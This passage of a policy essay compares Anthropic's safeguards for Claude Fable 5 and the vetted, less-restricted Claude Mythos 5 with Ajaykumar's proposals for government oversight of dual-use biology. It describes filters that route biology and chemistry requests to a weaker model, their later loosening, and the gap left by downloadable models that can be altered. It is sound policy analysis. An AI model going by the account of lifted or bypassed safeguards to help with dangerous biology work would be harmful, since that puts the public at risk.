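Anthropic's safeguards are close to what Ajaykumar meant by compliance measures that come with innovation. The company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that pass certain biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, though it expected them to act in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. By August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent while still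 barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Ajaykumar had already warned in her December 2024 brief that limits on dual-use technology can hold back life-saving research.

In June, Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. At first, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it. A later version is meant for both biology research and cybersecurity, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it is available only to organisations that pass the company's vetting. This resembles Ajaykumar's idea of keeping dangerous biology away from unauthorised people. But the September cases involved working scientists, some with state backing, so vetting has to examine the purpose of the research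 as well as the researcher's credentials.

The arrangement is also voluntary, whereas Ajaykumar wanted governments to set the rules. Gounder points out that no law required Anthropic to block the five users. One company's filters also do not cover models that people can download and alter. Ajaykumar's most useful answer to that problem is in her December 2024 brief, where she argues that governments should closely monitor materials and equipment because the uses of a technology are so hard to watch. She recommends stricter export controls, registration of components and outside audits of suppliers. Such checks would apply whichever chatbot a person had used, but Gounder notes that one of them, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, is still incomplete.
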